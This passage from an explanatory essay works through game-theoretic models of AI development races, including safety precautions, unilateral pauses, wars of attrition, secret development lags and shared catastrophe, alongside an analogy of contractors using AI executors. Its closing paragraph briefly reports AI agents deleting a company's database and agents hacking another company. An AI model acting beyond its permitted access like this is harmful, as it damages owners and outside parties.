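A higher *µ* makes capability matter more relative to precautions, so teams gain less by cutting precautions and the race is safer. As *µ* approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions.

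More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms mean more danger when firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

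Surprisingly, knowledge about capabilities makes disaster more likely. A team that knows nothing about its position weighs a cut in safety against its effect on an average race, where a small cut seldom changes who wins. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a much stronger reason to cut safety. Secrecy is not always better, though. With low enmity and little difference in capability, as in the last row of the table, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

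The result concerns a rival's capability, not whether the rival is keeping a promise to be careful. An inspector who confirms to Firm 1 that Firm 2's manager reads the quotes makes it easier for Firm 1 to wait. If the inspector also reveals that the two executors are equally fast, Firm 1 learns that it has no lead to give up by waiting.

### When the racer bears the risk

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster ruins everybody. In the main model of Han and colleagues' development race, only the player who takes a risk bears it, as a chance *p* of a setback that wipes out everything that player has won. Unsafe players move *s* times as fast as safe ones, and safe players pay a cost *c* in every round. Each round brings in some income, *b*, which the two players share in proportion to their speed, and there is a large prize at the end.

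If the race is short, the prize matters far more than *c* or *b*. Payoffs here are per round, in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds safe development takes. Each player gets 1/2 if both are safe and (1 − *p*)*s*/2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, that player gets (1 − *p*)*s* and the safe one gets nothing.

In Han and colleagues' model, players copy whoever is doing better, with occasional errors, rather than working out their best reply. Safe play tends to win out if it does better on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. This happens when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 per cent when *s* is 1.5. Below the earlier threshold of 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 per cent, unsafe play spreads and leaves all the players better off than safe play would. Between 33 and 78 per cent, players would do better if all were safe, but unsafe play spreads anyway. The researchers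 argue for regulation only in this middle range, because enforcing safety below 33 per cent would make the players worse off. Their comparison does not count harm to people outside the race.

Safe play spreads when the chance of a setback, *p*, is above 78 per cent, but even then a player does worse by being safe alone. A safe player gets nothing against a rival who is sure to be unsafe, so being unsafe is the better reply unless a setback is certain. Against a safe rival, the best reply is to be safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/(2*s*), which is 67 per cent. The short race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is between 33 and 67 per cent and an assurance game when *p* is higher.

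The result depends on the model's assumption that nobody gets the prize after a setback, even if a safe rival is still in the race. If the survivor instead took the prize whenever one player failed, and two unsafe players failed independently, a safe player would do better than a second unsafe one once *p* passed about 54 per cent. A contractor's situation is closer to this version, since a rival that ruins itself with bad quotes leaves its customers for others to win.

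In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, the values Han and colleagues use in their examples, a lone safe player earns 0.6 a round against an unsafe rival. It would earn 2(1 − *p*) by being unsafe as well, so being safe earns more if *p*, the risk of a setback, is above 70 per cent. The model also includes a chance in each round that customers find out about an unsafe player and refuse its product. If that chance is above about 43 per cent, being safe alone earns more even when a setback is impossible, because the safe player gets the whole market often enough to cover its costs.

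Players in the long race can also be too cautious. If customers never find out who is unsafe, two players earn more by both being unsafe whenever *p* is below 50 per cent. But players who start safe and then copy their rival tend to beat unsafe ones once *p* is above 25 per cent. Between 25 and 50 per cent, players therefore settle on safety when they would earn more by taking risks, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in that range.

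More competitors make safety harder to sustain in a short race. With five players, safe play spreads only when *p* is above 94 per cent, since a single unsafe player can take the prize from the rest. All of these figures also assume that any player can meet any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the race on networks where a few players have many more connections than others, and unsafe play became less common in almost all the conditions they tried.

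### A state that pauses while its rival races

Roussel and colleagues ask when a state would want a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Their answer depends on four quantities. The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leading state is ahead. The winner's advantage, *W*, is the share of the benefit that the loser misses, from 0 to 1. The cost of losing control, *C*, is the harm of a catastrophe, which both states suffer, relative to the benefit of winning safely. Technological uncertainty, σ, is high when even a large lead does not make winning certain.

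A state that pauses can still win, but it gives up 0.15 of its capability to remove the 15 per cent chance of catastrophe that comes with racing. When both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Writing *k* for 0.15/σ, the leader should pause against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(exp(*k*) − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1

and the laggard should pause when the leader pauses if

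*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − exp(−*k*))*P* − 1

Suppose that the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), Δ is 0.2, σ is 0.1, and losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good (*C* = 2). Then *P* is 88 per cent and *k* is 1.5. Because *k* is above the leader's threshold of 1.35, the leader should pause even though its rival races. The laggard should race whether the leader pauses or races, because *k* is below its threshold in both cases (3.56 and about 16).

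Pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 per cent. It also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to just under 6, because only a win by the laggard is then dangerous. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.45 to 0.51. The laggard gets 0.21 by racing and would get 0.12 if it paused too.

A larger lead does not simply make restraint easier. With the other figures unchanged, the equilibrium depends on the lead as follows:

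| Leader's lead (Δ) | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.03 | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| About 0.03 to 0.17 | Both race |
| Above about 0.17 | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

Evenly matched states can hold back together, but a small lead removes that possibility. The laggard now gains more by racing against a paused leader, and the leader is not far enough ahead to pause alone. The leader can do that only once its lead slightly exceeds the 0.15 it gives up for safety.

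The laggard will pause too if losing does it less harm or the race is less predictable. In the case above, if the loser keeps 40 per cent of the benefit, the laggard's threshold falls to about 1.7, which is below *C*. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold falls to about 1.6, because speeding up is less likely to change who wins a more uncertain race. In either case, the only equilibrium is for both states to pause, and neither needs a promise from the other.

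All of this depends on what states believe about *C*. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay on the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says current spending suggests that the great powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. The essay claims only that a pause need not be against a state's interest, and it does not predict that one will happen.

### What the three models assume

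In all three models, players choose how to behave before they see how the race is going. Armstrong and colleagues' teams set their safety once, and Roussel and colleagues' states decide once whether to pause. Han and colleagues include players who copy their rival's last move, but no player can slow down when it is ahead and speed up when its lead shrinks. A leader could do better with a more flexible plan. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety work, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing such a game were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, as Roussel and colleagues' laggard does.

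The risks in these models are assumptions, and two of the models also tie risk to speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model and in that of Roussel and colleagues, each point of safety given up adds exactly one point of speed, so lowering the assumed danger of racing also lowers its advantage. If the chance of catastrophe in the state model were 5 per cent instead of 15, two evenly matched states with σ = 0.1 would each pause against a racing rival once *C* passed about 5.2, compared with 8.9. Oddly, less danger would make a lone pause easier to justify, because a racing state that takes a third of the risk also gets only a third of the extra speed. If the speed stayed the same while the danger fell, a lone pause would be harder to justify. Han and colleagues avoid this problem by setting *s* and *p* separately. The contractors' game also avoids it, because a slow check may catch far fewer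 mistakes than a quick one.

The models also describe a race that is won only once, so a lead used up on safety may be gone for good. An executor's lead, if it has one, returns with every quote. A contractor can also undo a decision to slow down alone more easily, since it can drop the manager again if the check isn't worth it, while a state that has paused for a year cannot recover the time.

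## What if each side waits for the other to slow first?

Two firms may both stay fast even when each would be better off slowing down. In the chicken game described earlier, with *w* = 6, *x* = 4 and an error rate of 5 per cent, each firm loses 7.5 thousand dollars a week while both are fast. A firm that brings back its manager while its rival stays fast loses 6.5, so slowing down saves it 1 a week. But a firm that stays fast until its rival slows down will then gain 1 a week, so each has a reason to bear the losses a little longer. This standoff does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, where neither firm gains by slowing down alone.

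### The war of attrition

A war of attrition is a contest in which continuing reduces both sides' payoffs and the side that gives up first loses the prize. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) introduced the model to study animals that settle disputes by displaying at each other without fighting. The animal that displays for longer wins. Winning is worth *V* more than losing, and each side's payoff falls by *c* per unit of time, so a long contest reduces the winner's payoff as much as the loser's.

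A fixed quitting time cannot be an equilibrium, so quitting times must be random. If everyone planned to quit after five weeks, a contestant who stayed for five weeks and a day would win every time. If everyone planned to stay until the cost exceeded half the prize, they would lose money on average, and each would do better to quit at once.

Suppose Firm 1 is deciding whether to stay for one more short stretch of time, *dt*. Staying costs *c* × *dt*. If Firm 2 gives up at a rate *h*, there is a chance *h* × *dt* that Firm 1 wins *V* during that stretch. Firm 1 would certainly stay if *hV* were more than *c*, and would quit at once if it were less. It is willing to leave its quitting time to chance only if the two are equal, which gives

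*h* = *c*/*V*

If *V* = 60 and *c* = 3, each firm gives up at a rate of 5 per cent a week. The race ends when either firm gives up, so it ends at a rate of 10 per cent a week and lasts 10 weeks on average. Each firm therefore pays 30 on average, and together they spend as much as the prize is worth. Each has an even chance of winning 60, so it expects to gain nothing compared with giving up on the first day. About one race in seven lasts more than 20 weeks, and then even the winner pays more than the prize is worth.

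A higher weekly cost *c* shortens the race but doesn't reduce each firm's average total cost. If *c* rises to 6, the average race lasts 5 weeks and still costs each firm 30. If a more accurate executor halves *c* to 1.5 and the prize stays the same, the average race lasts 20 weeks.

A firm might try to end the contest by announcing that it will never give in, but the announcement alone won't work, because every firm would say the same. Maynard Smith also considered contestants whose announcements are always true. A contestant that reveals it will quit before its costs reach *V* loses to any rival that waits. One that reveals it will stay past that point can beat a rival, but when two such contestants meet, both run up costs above *V*, so this strategy does not take over a population of animals. A firm facing a single rival has more to gain from commitment. If Firm 1 dismisses its manager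 and cannot easily hire another, Firm 2 may conclude that it should give in now.

The two sides can also avoid the losses of a long contest by letting some difference between them decide who gives way, even one that has no effect on who would win. Maynard Smith showed that "whoever arrived first keeps the prize" is a stable rule, as long as the first arrival is ready to hold out until it has lost more than the prize is worth. He cited an experiment with hamadryas baboons in which a male that had watched another male pair with a female did not challenge him. When the same two males swapped roles with a different female, the new onlooker also held back.

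Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found that a range of such lopsided equilibria generally exists when each side knows only what the prize is worth to itself, so the 10-week race is one of many possible outcomes. Two contractors might settle on a rule that whichever firm sped up first stays fast and the other slows down. This would avoid the standoff but leave one firm sending out unchecked quotes.

A pre-emption game has the opposite incentive, because the prize goes to the side that moves first. Suppose a careful inspection of a leaking roof would make a repair job more profitable, but the first firm to quote gets the job. Each firm wants to quote just before its rival, so both quote earlier and earlier until the gain from being first barely makes up for the rushed inspection. Quotes and trades fit this description, and so does the original decision to drop the manager if the first fast firm keeps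 the customers it wins. Fear of a first strike can create the same pressure between armies, as a later section discusses. The war of attrition fits the later stage of the race, when both sides are already fast, speed is costing them money, and each would rather the other went back to checking.

### When two developers should stop

A war of attrition ends with one side still going, so both sides stop only if the survivor also wants to stop once its rival has. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study AI developers in this position in *Racing to Ruin*. They begin with remarks from January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The model is about development speed and is separate from the one in their *Cooperating Against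 Catastrophe*, where firms can choose any pace.

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, depends only on the leader's technology level and never falls as that level rises. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so once both firms have stopped, they keep their profits and face no further risk.

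A firm that advances for one more month raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. If the month adds 2 per cent to profits and carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, the firm should continue. It should stop once the monthly risk reaches the percentage gain. The model's stopping threshold is the point where this happens for a firm that is level with its rival and assumes the rival will advance no further.

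Before the threshold, each firm is too optimistic in assuming that its rival is about to stop. It keeps going to gain ground, but the rival keeps going for the same reason, so both take on more risk and neither gets ahead.

If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither goes past the threshold. Suppose both have reached it and Firm 1 stops for good. Even with its rival standing still, Firm 2 would now risk more than it gained by advancing, so it stops too. Firm 1 can foresee this and knows that by stopping it will stop them both. If it continued, it would do no better than a firm whose rival stood still, and that is already worse than stopping. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, since each can count on the others to follow.

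The race also always goes at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never left the starting point. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm a monopolist. They assume that a firm's own progress is worth at least as much, in percentage terms, when its rival is more advanced. The last firm still advancing faces a rival that has made some progress, so it has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist. An agreement to stop together before the monopolist's stopping point fails, because each firm would do better by continuing alone after the other had stopped.

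In one of their examples, progress lowers production costs, and the two firms compete by choosing how much to sell. Each unit initially costs 1 to produce, no customer would pay more than 5, and the hazard is constant at 0.5 per unit of time. The monopolist stops at time 0.511, and the threshold is at 0.588. The chance of disaster is 22.5 per cent by the first time and 25.5 per cent by the second, so competition seems to add only 3 percentage points.

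That comparison makes the race look better than it is, because the "monopolist" still has a rival selling at the old cost and gains partly at that rival's expense. The same formulas imply that if the two firms could commit to a common stopping point, they would not start at all. Advancing to the threshold raises each firm's profits by about 23 per cent but carries a 25.5 per cent chance of losing everything.

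The harm from racing also depends on how dangerous the technology is. In Gan's three-laboratory example, racing adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe if the chance at full speed is 75 per cent, a figure from the AI Futures Project. It adds 21 points if the chance at full speed is 25 per cent, a figure from a group of forecasters. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 per cent.

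Fudenberg and Koh also consider other kinds of danger. If each advancing firm adds to the hazard, the race can go further, because a firm that stops makes it safer for the other to continue. The risk that a single firm creates on its own then sets the limit. If the danger persists after both firms have stopped, its growth rate restrains them. Even a severe hazard stops neither firm if it is constant, because a firm faces it whether it stops or not. A uniformly higher persistent hazard even prolongs the race, since firms that expect to lose everything anyway have less to protect.

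### When news of a stop arrives late

The argument for the threshold relies on Firm 2 seeing that Firm 1 has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the news arrives after a random delay, at a rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped falls behind and remains exposed to the disaster its rival may cause. A firm that has heard nothing can infer little, since its rival may already have stopped.

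Their main example has a constant hazard high enough that both firms should stop immediately. Time is measured so that a disaster comes after one unit of racing on average. In units of a firm's current profit per unit of time, their formulas give the following values:

| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 0.74 |

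If news is slow enough, racing forever becomes self-enforcing. A firm that stops alone gives up some profit, and its rival is unlikely to find out before disaster strikes, so each firm does better to race as long as the other does. In the example, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. At a delay of 15, the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster, but that is enough to make stopping worthwhile because two stopped firms are worth so much more than two racing ones. Even with slower news, stopping together remains an equilibrium, so the firms might still avoid the race if each expected the other to stop.

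When news travels fast, each firm wants to stop second, because the firm that stops first loses ground until the other finds out. This creates a small war of attrition. The prize is the extra progress made during the delay, and the cost is the danger that both firms face while they hold out. Stopping second is worth about 0.63 more than stopping first when the average delay is a tenth of a time unit, and about 0.07 more when it is a hundredth. The cost of holding out hardly changes, so by the *c*/*V* rule the firms give in sooner when the prize is smaller. Fudenberg and Koh prove, under some conditions on profits and risk, that the expected distance past the threshold shrinks to zero as news gets faster, roughly in proportion to the delay.

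### Trust in a rival's rationality

So far each firm has been certain that its rival would follow it in stopping. Fudenberg and Koh then allow that the rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. A firm whose leaders were convinced that the technology was harmless might behave this way. Each firm knows whether it is rational but can only estimate the chance that its rival is.

Rational firms can stop in two ways. They can stop together at a moment both expect, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. With an average news delay of 2 time units, the example gives three zones:

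| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Race forever in every equilibrium |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Either stop together at once or race forever, depending on what each expects |
| Above 17.4% | Can stop together, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever if trust is well above this level |

In the middle zone, a firm will stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same moment, but it will not stop first. In the top zone, it will stop first if its rival seems likely to hold out. Two rational firms could still race forever, but this limits the chance that they will. If each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other is rational, the chance of an endless race between two rational firms is at most 4.4 per cent.

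Faster news can make matters worse before it makes them better. Suppose a firm thinks there is about a 1 in 12 chance that its rival is rational, or odds of about 0.09. If the rival never stops, stopping lowers the firm's payoff by 0.44, from 1.18 to 0.74. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if its benefit when the rival is rational is at least 0.44 divided by those odds, or about 4.8.

Two firms that plan to stop together could each instead keep racing until news confirms that the other has stopped. When news is slow, disaster will probably come first, so a rational firm does better to stop on schedule. Faster news reduces the loss from waiting. Once the average delay falls below about 2.3 time units, that loss is less than 4.8 against a rational rival, and the plan fails because each firm keeps racing until it sees that the other has stopped.

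Stopping first becomes more attractive as news travels faster, because a rational rival will follow sooner. The benefit reaches 4.8 only when the average delay falls below about 0.56. At delays between 0.56 and 2.3, neither stopping together nor stopping first works, and rational firms race forever. Below 0.56, a firm does better to stop first if its rival is likely to hold out, though the firms still cannot rely on stopping together. Even with instant news, the proven upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is about 30 per cent at this level of trust.

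The trust required is low because racing is so disastrous in the example. A firm that stops at odds of 0.09 still thinks there is an 11 in 12 chance that its rival will carry on until the disaster happens. The firm risks little by stopping in case its rival stops too, but this does little to make the world safer.

### Review delays can be dropped and restored

Whether stopping is permanent matters as much as how quickly news arrives. At the threshold, Firm 2 stops because it knows that Firm 1 will never move again. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threshold would no longer limit the race, because each firm's threat to start again could keep both going past it. The same threat could also help them by persuading both to stop before the threshold and stay stopped. They leave these cases to later work. The assumption of permanence is usually wrong for a decision race, because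 a laboratory that cancels a training run can start another, and a contractor can reverse its choice even more easily.

If giving in is temporary, so is the prize for outlasting a rival. In the chicken game at the start of this section, a firm that stays fast alone earns 1 a week and its slow rival loses 6.5, a difference of 7.5. Suppose a firm that gives in keeps its manager for *T* weeks, after which both firms are fast again and the standoff restarts. The prize *V* is then 7.5 × *T*. Holding out costs *c* = 1 a week, because a firm loses 7.5 a week when both are fast and 6.5 when it alone is slow.

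If a firm that gives in stays slow for 8 weeks, the prize is 60, each firm gives in at a rate of about 1.7 per cent a week, and the standoff lasts 30 weeks on average. If it stays slow for only one week, the prize is 7.5 and the standoff lasts 3.75 weeks on average, but the next standoff also starts sooner. In the symmetric equilibrium, the average standoff lasts 3.75 times as long as the slow spell that follows, so both firms are fast about 79 per cent of the time, however long that spell is. Each loses 6.5 a week on average, the same as if it let its rival be the only fast firm permanently.

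## Can a danger shared by both rivals make them slow together?

Two rivals have a stronger reason to slow down together when going too fast could put both out of business. Fudenberg and Koh study this case in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which they wrote after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. It models development speed, as the earlier *Racing to Ruin* does, but allows a firm that stops to start again.

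### How the model works

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and a firm's capability *A* is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold marks the capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A racing firm's capability therefore grows faster than the threshold. Moving at exactly *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, makes a firm's capability grow at the same rate as the threshold.

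The danger depends only on how far the leading firm is above the threshold. There is no risk at or below it. Above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits, even while they pause for safety to catch up. The hazard stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold.

Before a disaster, a firm earns exp(*αA* − *βA'*) per unit of time, so its profits rise at rate *α* with its own capability *A* and fall at rate *β* with its rival's capability *A'*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow when they advance at the same pace. Each firm discounts future profits at rate *r* and counts a disaster only as a loss of its own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

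The effective hazard, λ, is a single number that summarizes a growing danger during a race. It is the constant hazard that would give two firms the same expected payoff as the rising hazard they face, if they started level with each other and with safety and then raced forever. It is an average of the hazards along the way, with more weight on the dates that contribute more to the firms' payoff. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at zero, reaches 0.9 after about 0.28 time units of racing, and keeps rising. The effective hazard is only 0.9 because the firms care most about the early part of the race.

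### When firms race and when they pace

If both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and escapes the effective hazard. Pacing together is worth it when the hazard is at least as large as the growth. A leader that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival's progress continues to eat into its profits. These two amounts divide the possibilities into three regions:

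| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| From (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α* | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only |

The table describes Markov perfect equilibria, in which firms base their choices only on current capabilities and the safety threshold, not on past actions. It compares two strategies. In one, firms always race. In the other, a firm that is behind races to catch up, the leader decides when to wait for it, and both then move at the speed of safety.

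With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so an effective hazard of 0.9 is in the middle region. If *r* is 3, two firms that start level with safety each get 0.4 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, in multiples of their initial profit per unit of time. Both would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh show why one firm cannot end the race simply by slowing down first. Suppose the leader is exactly at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 time units, and there is no danger until then. If the rival is committed to racing, the leader then has to race again without its lead, and its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the beginning. If the rival were willing to pace after catching up, the same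 slowdown would give the leader 0.370.

The leader would do better if it could change its rival's plans. In the development model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that convincingly commits to more caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that always races doesn't respond to anything.

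Once the firms are level, slowing down against a committed racer does not reduce the danger, because the racer is then the firm furthest ahead of safety. The cautious firm would lose profits and face the same chance of disaster. Only a firm with a lead can make both firms safer by itself. When the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a leader at the threshold gains by pacing for a while even if its rival will never pace in return, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

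The pacing equilibrium doesn't guarantee safety either. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the leader is above the threshold, two firms that are level with each other will pause for safety to catch up only if they are less than about 0.062 above the threshold. Firms that have raced for more than about 0.12 time units from the threshold are past this point and would race forever. An agreement to move at the same speed would not help, because both would expect more profit from racing than from waiting. A leader that starts above the threshold may also race a little further before it pauses, even when the effective hazard is above the upper boundary.

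### Threats and taking turns

Firms that remember the past can threaten each other with a grim trigger, under which both pace until either departs from pacing, and then both race forever. The threat is credible when the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, because racing is then a best reply to racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in this range, the trigger sustains permanent pacing if and only if pacing together is always worth at least as much to each firm as racing together.

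With the profits used here, that condition is an effective hazard of at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the same boundary as before. The threat therefore does not make permanent pacing possible at any lower level of danger, because the worst punishment available is a race, and firms prefer racing to pacing when the danger is low.

Memory can even support behaviour more dangerous than pacing. If the hazard above the threshold is constant and in the middle region, and *r* plus the hazard is less than *α*, the firms can take turns, with one racing while the other waits. A firm's profits grow so quickly during its own turn that it is willing to wait for the next one. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, even though the first turn already takes them above the safety threshold. The firms in the example are too impatient for this, since *r* = 3 is larger than *α* = 2, but it would work with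 *r* = 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6.

The shared danger limits how reckless firms can be. A firm that pauses can rely to some extent on its rival's wish to survive, because a disaster would end the rival's profits too. Fudenberg and Koh use this to calculate a minimum payoff that each firm can secure for itself when *r* is greater than *α* and *g* is more than one half. No equilibrium can be so dangerous that a firm would get less than this minimum, which limits the chance of disaster by any given date.

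### Hidden progress

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and deploy them after a fixed lag *L*. A model becomes visible to rivals, and begins to earn money and create risk, only when it is deployed. A firm can then race in secret for *L* units of time, and when its rival finds out, the firm has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) that the rival cannot close.

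In the middle region, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than a critical value, *L*\*, provided the hazard always stays below (1 − *g*)*α*. To find it, take *r* = 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2. While the rival is still pacing, the expected value of the cheater's profits falls at a rate of 2.4. This is 3 for discounting, minus 2 for its own progress, plus 0.5 for its rival's progress and 0.9 for the danger. Once the rival finds out and races too, its progress costs the cheater 1 instead of 0.5, so the rate is 2.9. The cheater's payoff is therefore

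*B*(*L*) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) × exp(−2.4*L*)

Pacing is worth 0.4. Cheating is worth the same when exp(−2.4*L*) = 0.232, which gives a lag of *L*\* ≈ 0.61. A firm that cheats at that lag gets a lead of about 0.30, and until a disaster happens its profits are about 36 per cent higher than in a level race.

The critical lag is very sensitive to the danger:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
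|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

A time unit has no fixed length. If a firm that races while its rival stands still would double its profits in a year, one unit is about 2.9 years, and 0.61 units is about 21 months. The other figures then look extreme, because each firm would value a dollar of profit due in a year at about 35 cents today, and racing would carry a 27 per cent chance of disaster each year.

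Fudenberg and Koh point out that outside evaluators who report on a firm's unreleased models would shorten the lag. But in this version, racing together is an equilibrium at every lag and every level of danger, because the firms start even and slowing down alone would not change the danger. Better information can make pacing possible, but each firm must still expect the other to pace.

### Faster safety work and more patient firms

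Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, although it also makes racing less dangerous. Racing firms get ahead of safety more slowly, but pacing firms can move faster and give up less growth. Fudenberg and Koh show that the second effect is at least as strong, so a higher *g* (the rate of safety progress) never makes pacing harder to sustain or racing easier.

Racing may remain an equilibrium even when safety progresses very fast. Suppose the hazard rises in proportion to the leader's distance above the safety threshold. As *g* approaches 1, a racing firm hardly pulls ahead of the threshold, so the danger it adds and the growth it would lose by slowing both shrink towards zero. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *r* = 3, pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard rises by at least 2 per unit of distance, and racing is one if it rises by no more than 4. At a slope of 3, both are equilibria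 however closely safety keeps up with the firms.

The outcome is different if the hazard jumps to a constant level as soon as the leader crosses the threshold. When that level is 0.9, racing in every situation stops being an equilibrium once *g* is above 0.55, because even the smallest step past the threshold carries the full danger.

Greater patience helps when the danger grows during the race, because patient firms care more about its later, riskier part. If the hazard is constant, patience does not move the boundaries between the regions, but it still allows a longer lag. In the example, cutting *r* from 3 to 1.5 raises *L*\* from 0.61 to 1.41.

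In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead treats safety as knowledge that laboratories produce. In Gan's illustrative figures, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. He also separates the danger of having a powerful model from the danger of training a stronger one, which ends as soon as a firm pauses. Both features make a pause more useful than in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Gan's two-country model it is still an equilibrium for both countries to race.

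Both firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also know exactly where the safety threshold is. Climate economists have studied a similar problem. Barrett argues that when avoiding a climate catastrophe is valuable enough, "nature herself enforces" a treaty, since no country gains by breaking it and causing the disaster. Countries still have to coordinate, because none can prevent the catastrophe alone. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* notes that such games have several equilibria, including one in which nobody contributes.

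A shared danger is less effective at restraining rivals when they are unsure where its threshold lies. In the experiment in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups had to reach a target to avert a catastrophe. When they knew that the target was $120, 90 per cent of groups would have reached it, compared with 30 per cent when $120 was only the average of the possible targets. AI developers have no agreed measure of how much capability is safe, so they are closer to the groups that did not know the target.

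### When is an executor's mistake a common disaster?

The common disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model has a clear counterpart in the contractors' game, but the lead does not, because the contractors do not build up a lasting one. In the prisoner's dilemma with *w* = 4, *x* = 6, *a* = 100 and *q* = 2 per cent, suppose that each firm that acts fast also adds a small weekly chance, *m*, of a mistake so bad that the city bans every contractor that uses an AI executor. A ban would cost each firm $2 million, or 2,000 in the units of the game.

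A firm that speeds up against a slow rival gains 4 in jobs and loses 2 to its ordinary mistakes, so it holds back if 2,000*m* is more than 2, that is, if *m* is above 0.1 per cent. Against a fast rival it gains 4 overall by speeding up, so it holds back only if *m* is above 0.2 per cent. This gives the same three regions: below 0.1 per cent both firms act fast, between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent they are in an assurance game, and above 0.2 per cent each stays slow whatever the other does.

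This assumes that the two firms' dangers add up. If a second fast firm added no danger, as in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, no value of *m* would slow a firm with a fast rival. Two executors that write separate quotes probably do add to each other's danger, since each can make its own mistake, but two that trade in the same fragile market may not add to it if either could start the same crash.

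Each firm holds back because of its own loss, not because its rival would lose too. If the city closed only the firm at fault, that firm would still lose $2 million and would have at least as much reason to be careful. Sharing the loss can weaken the incentive, because the careful firm closes along with the careless one and does not get its customers. UChicago News makes this point about AI developers, noting that causing a catastrophe is bad for business but everyone suffers whether or not their own firm caused it.

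Many mistakes by AI executors are not disasters for both rivals. Neither the deleted database at PocketOS nor a brief fall in prices like the one during Citigroup's mistaken sale would put rivals out of business. The harm can also fall mostly on outsiders. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes one such case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. The owner's payoffs include that harm only if it leads to liability or lost business.

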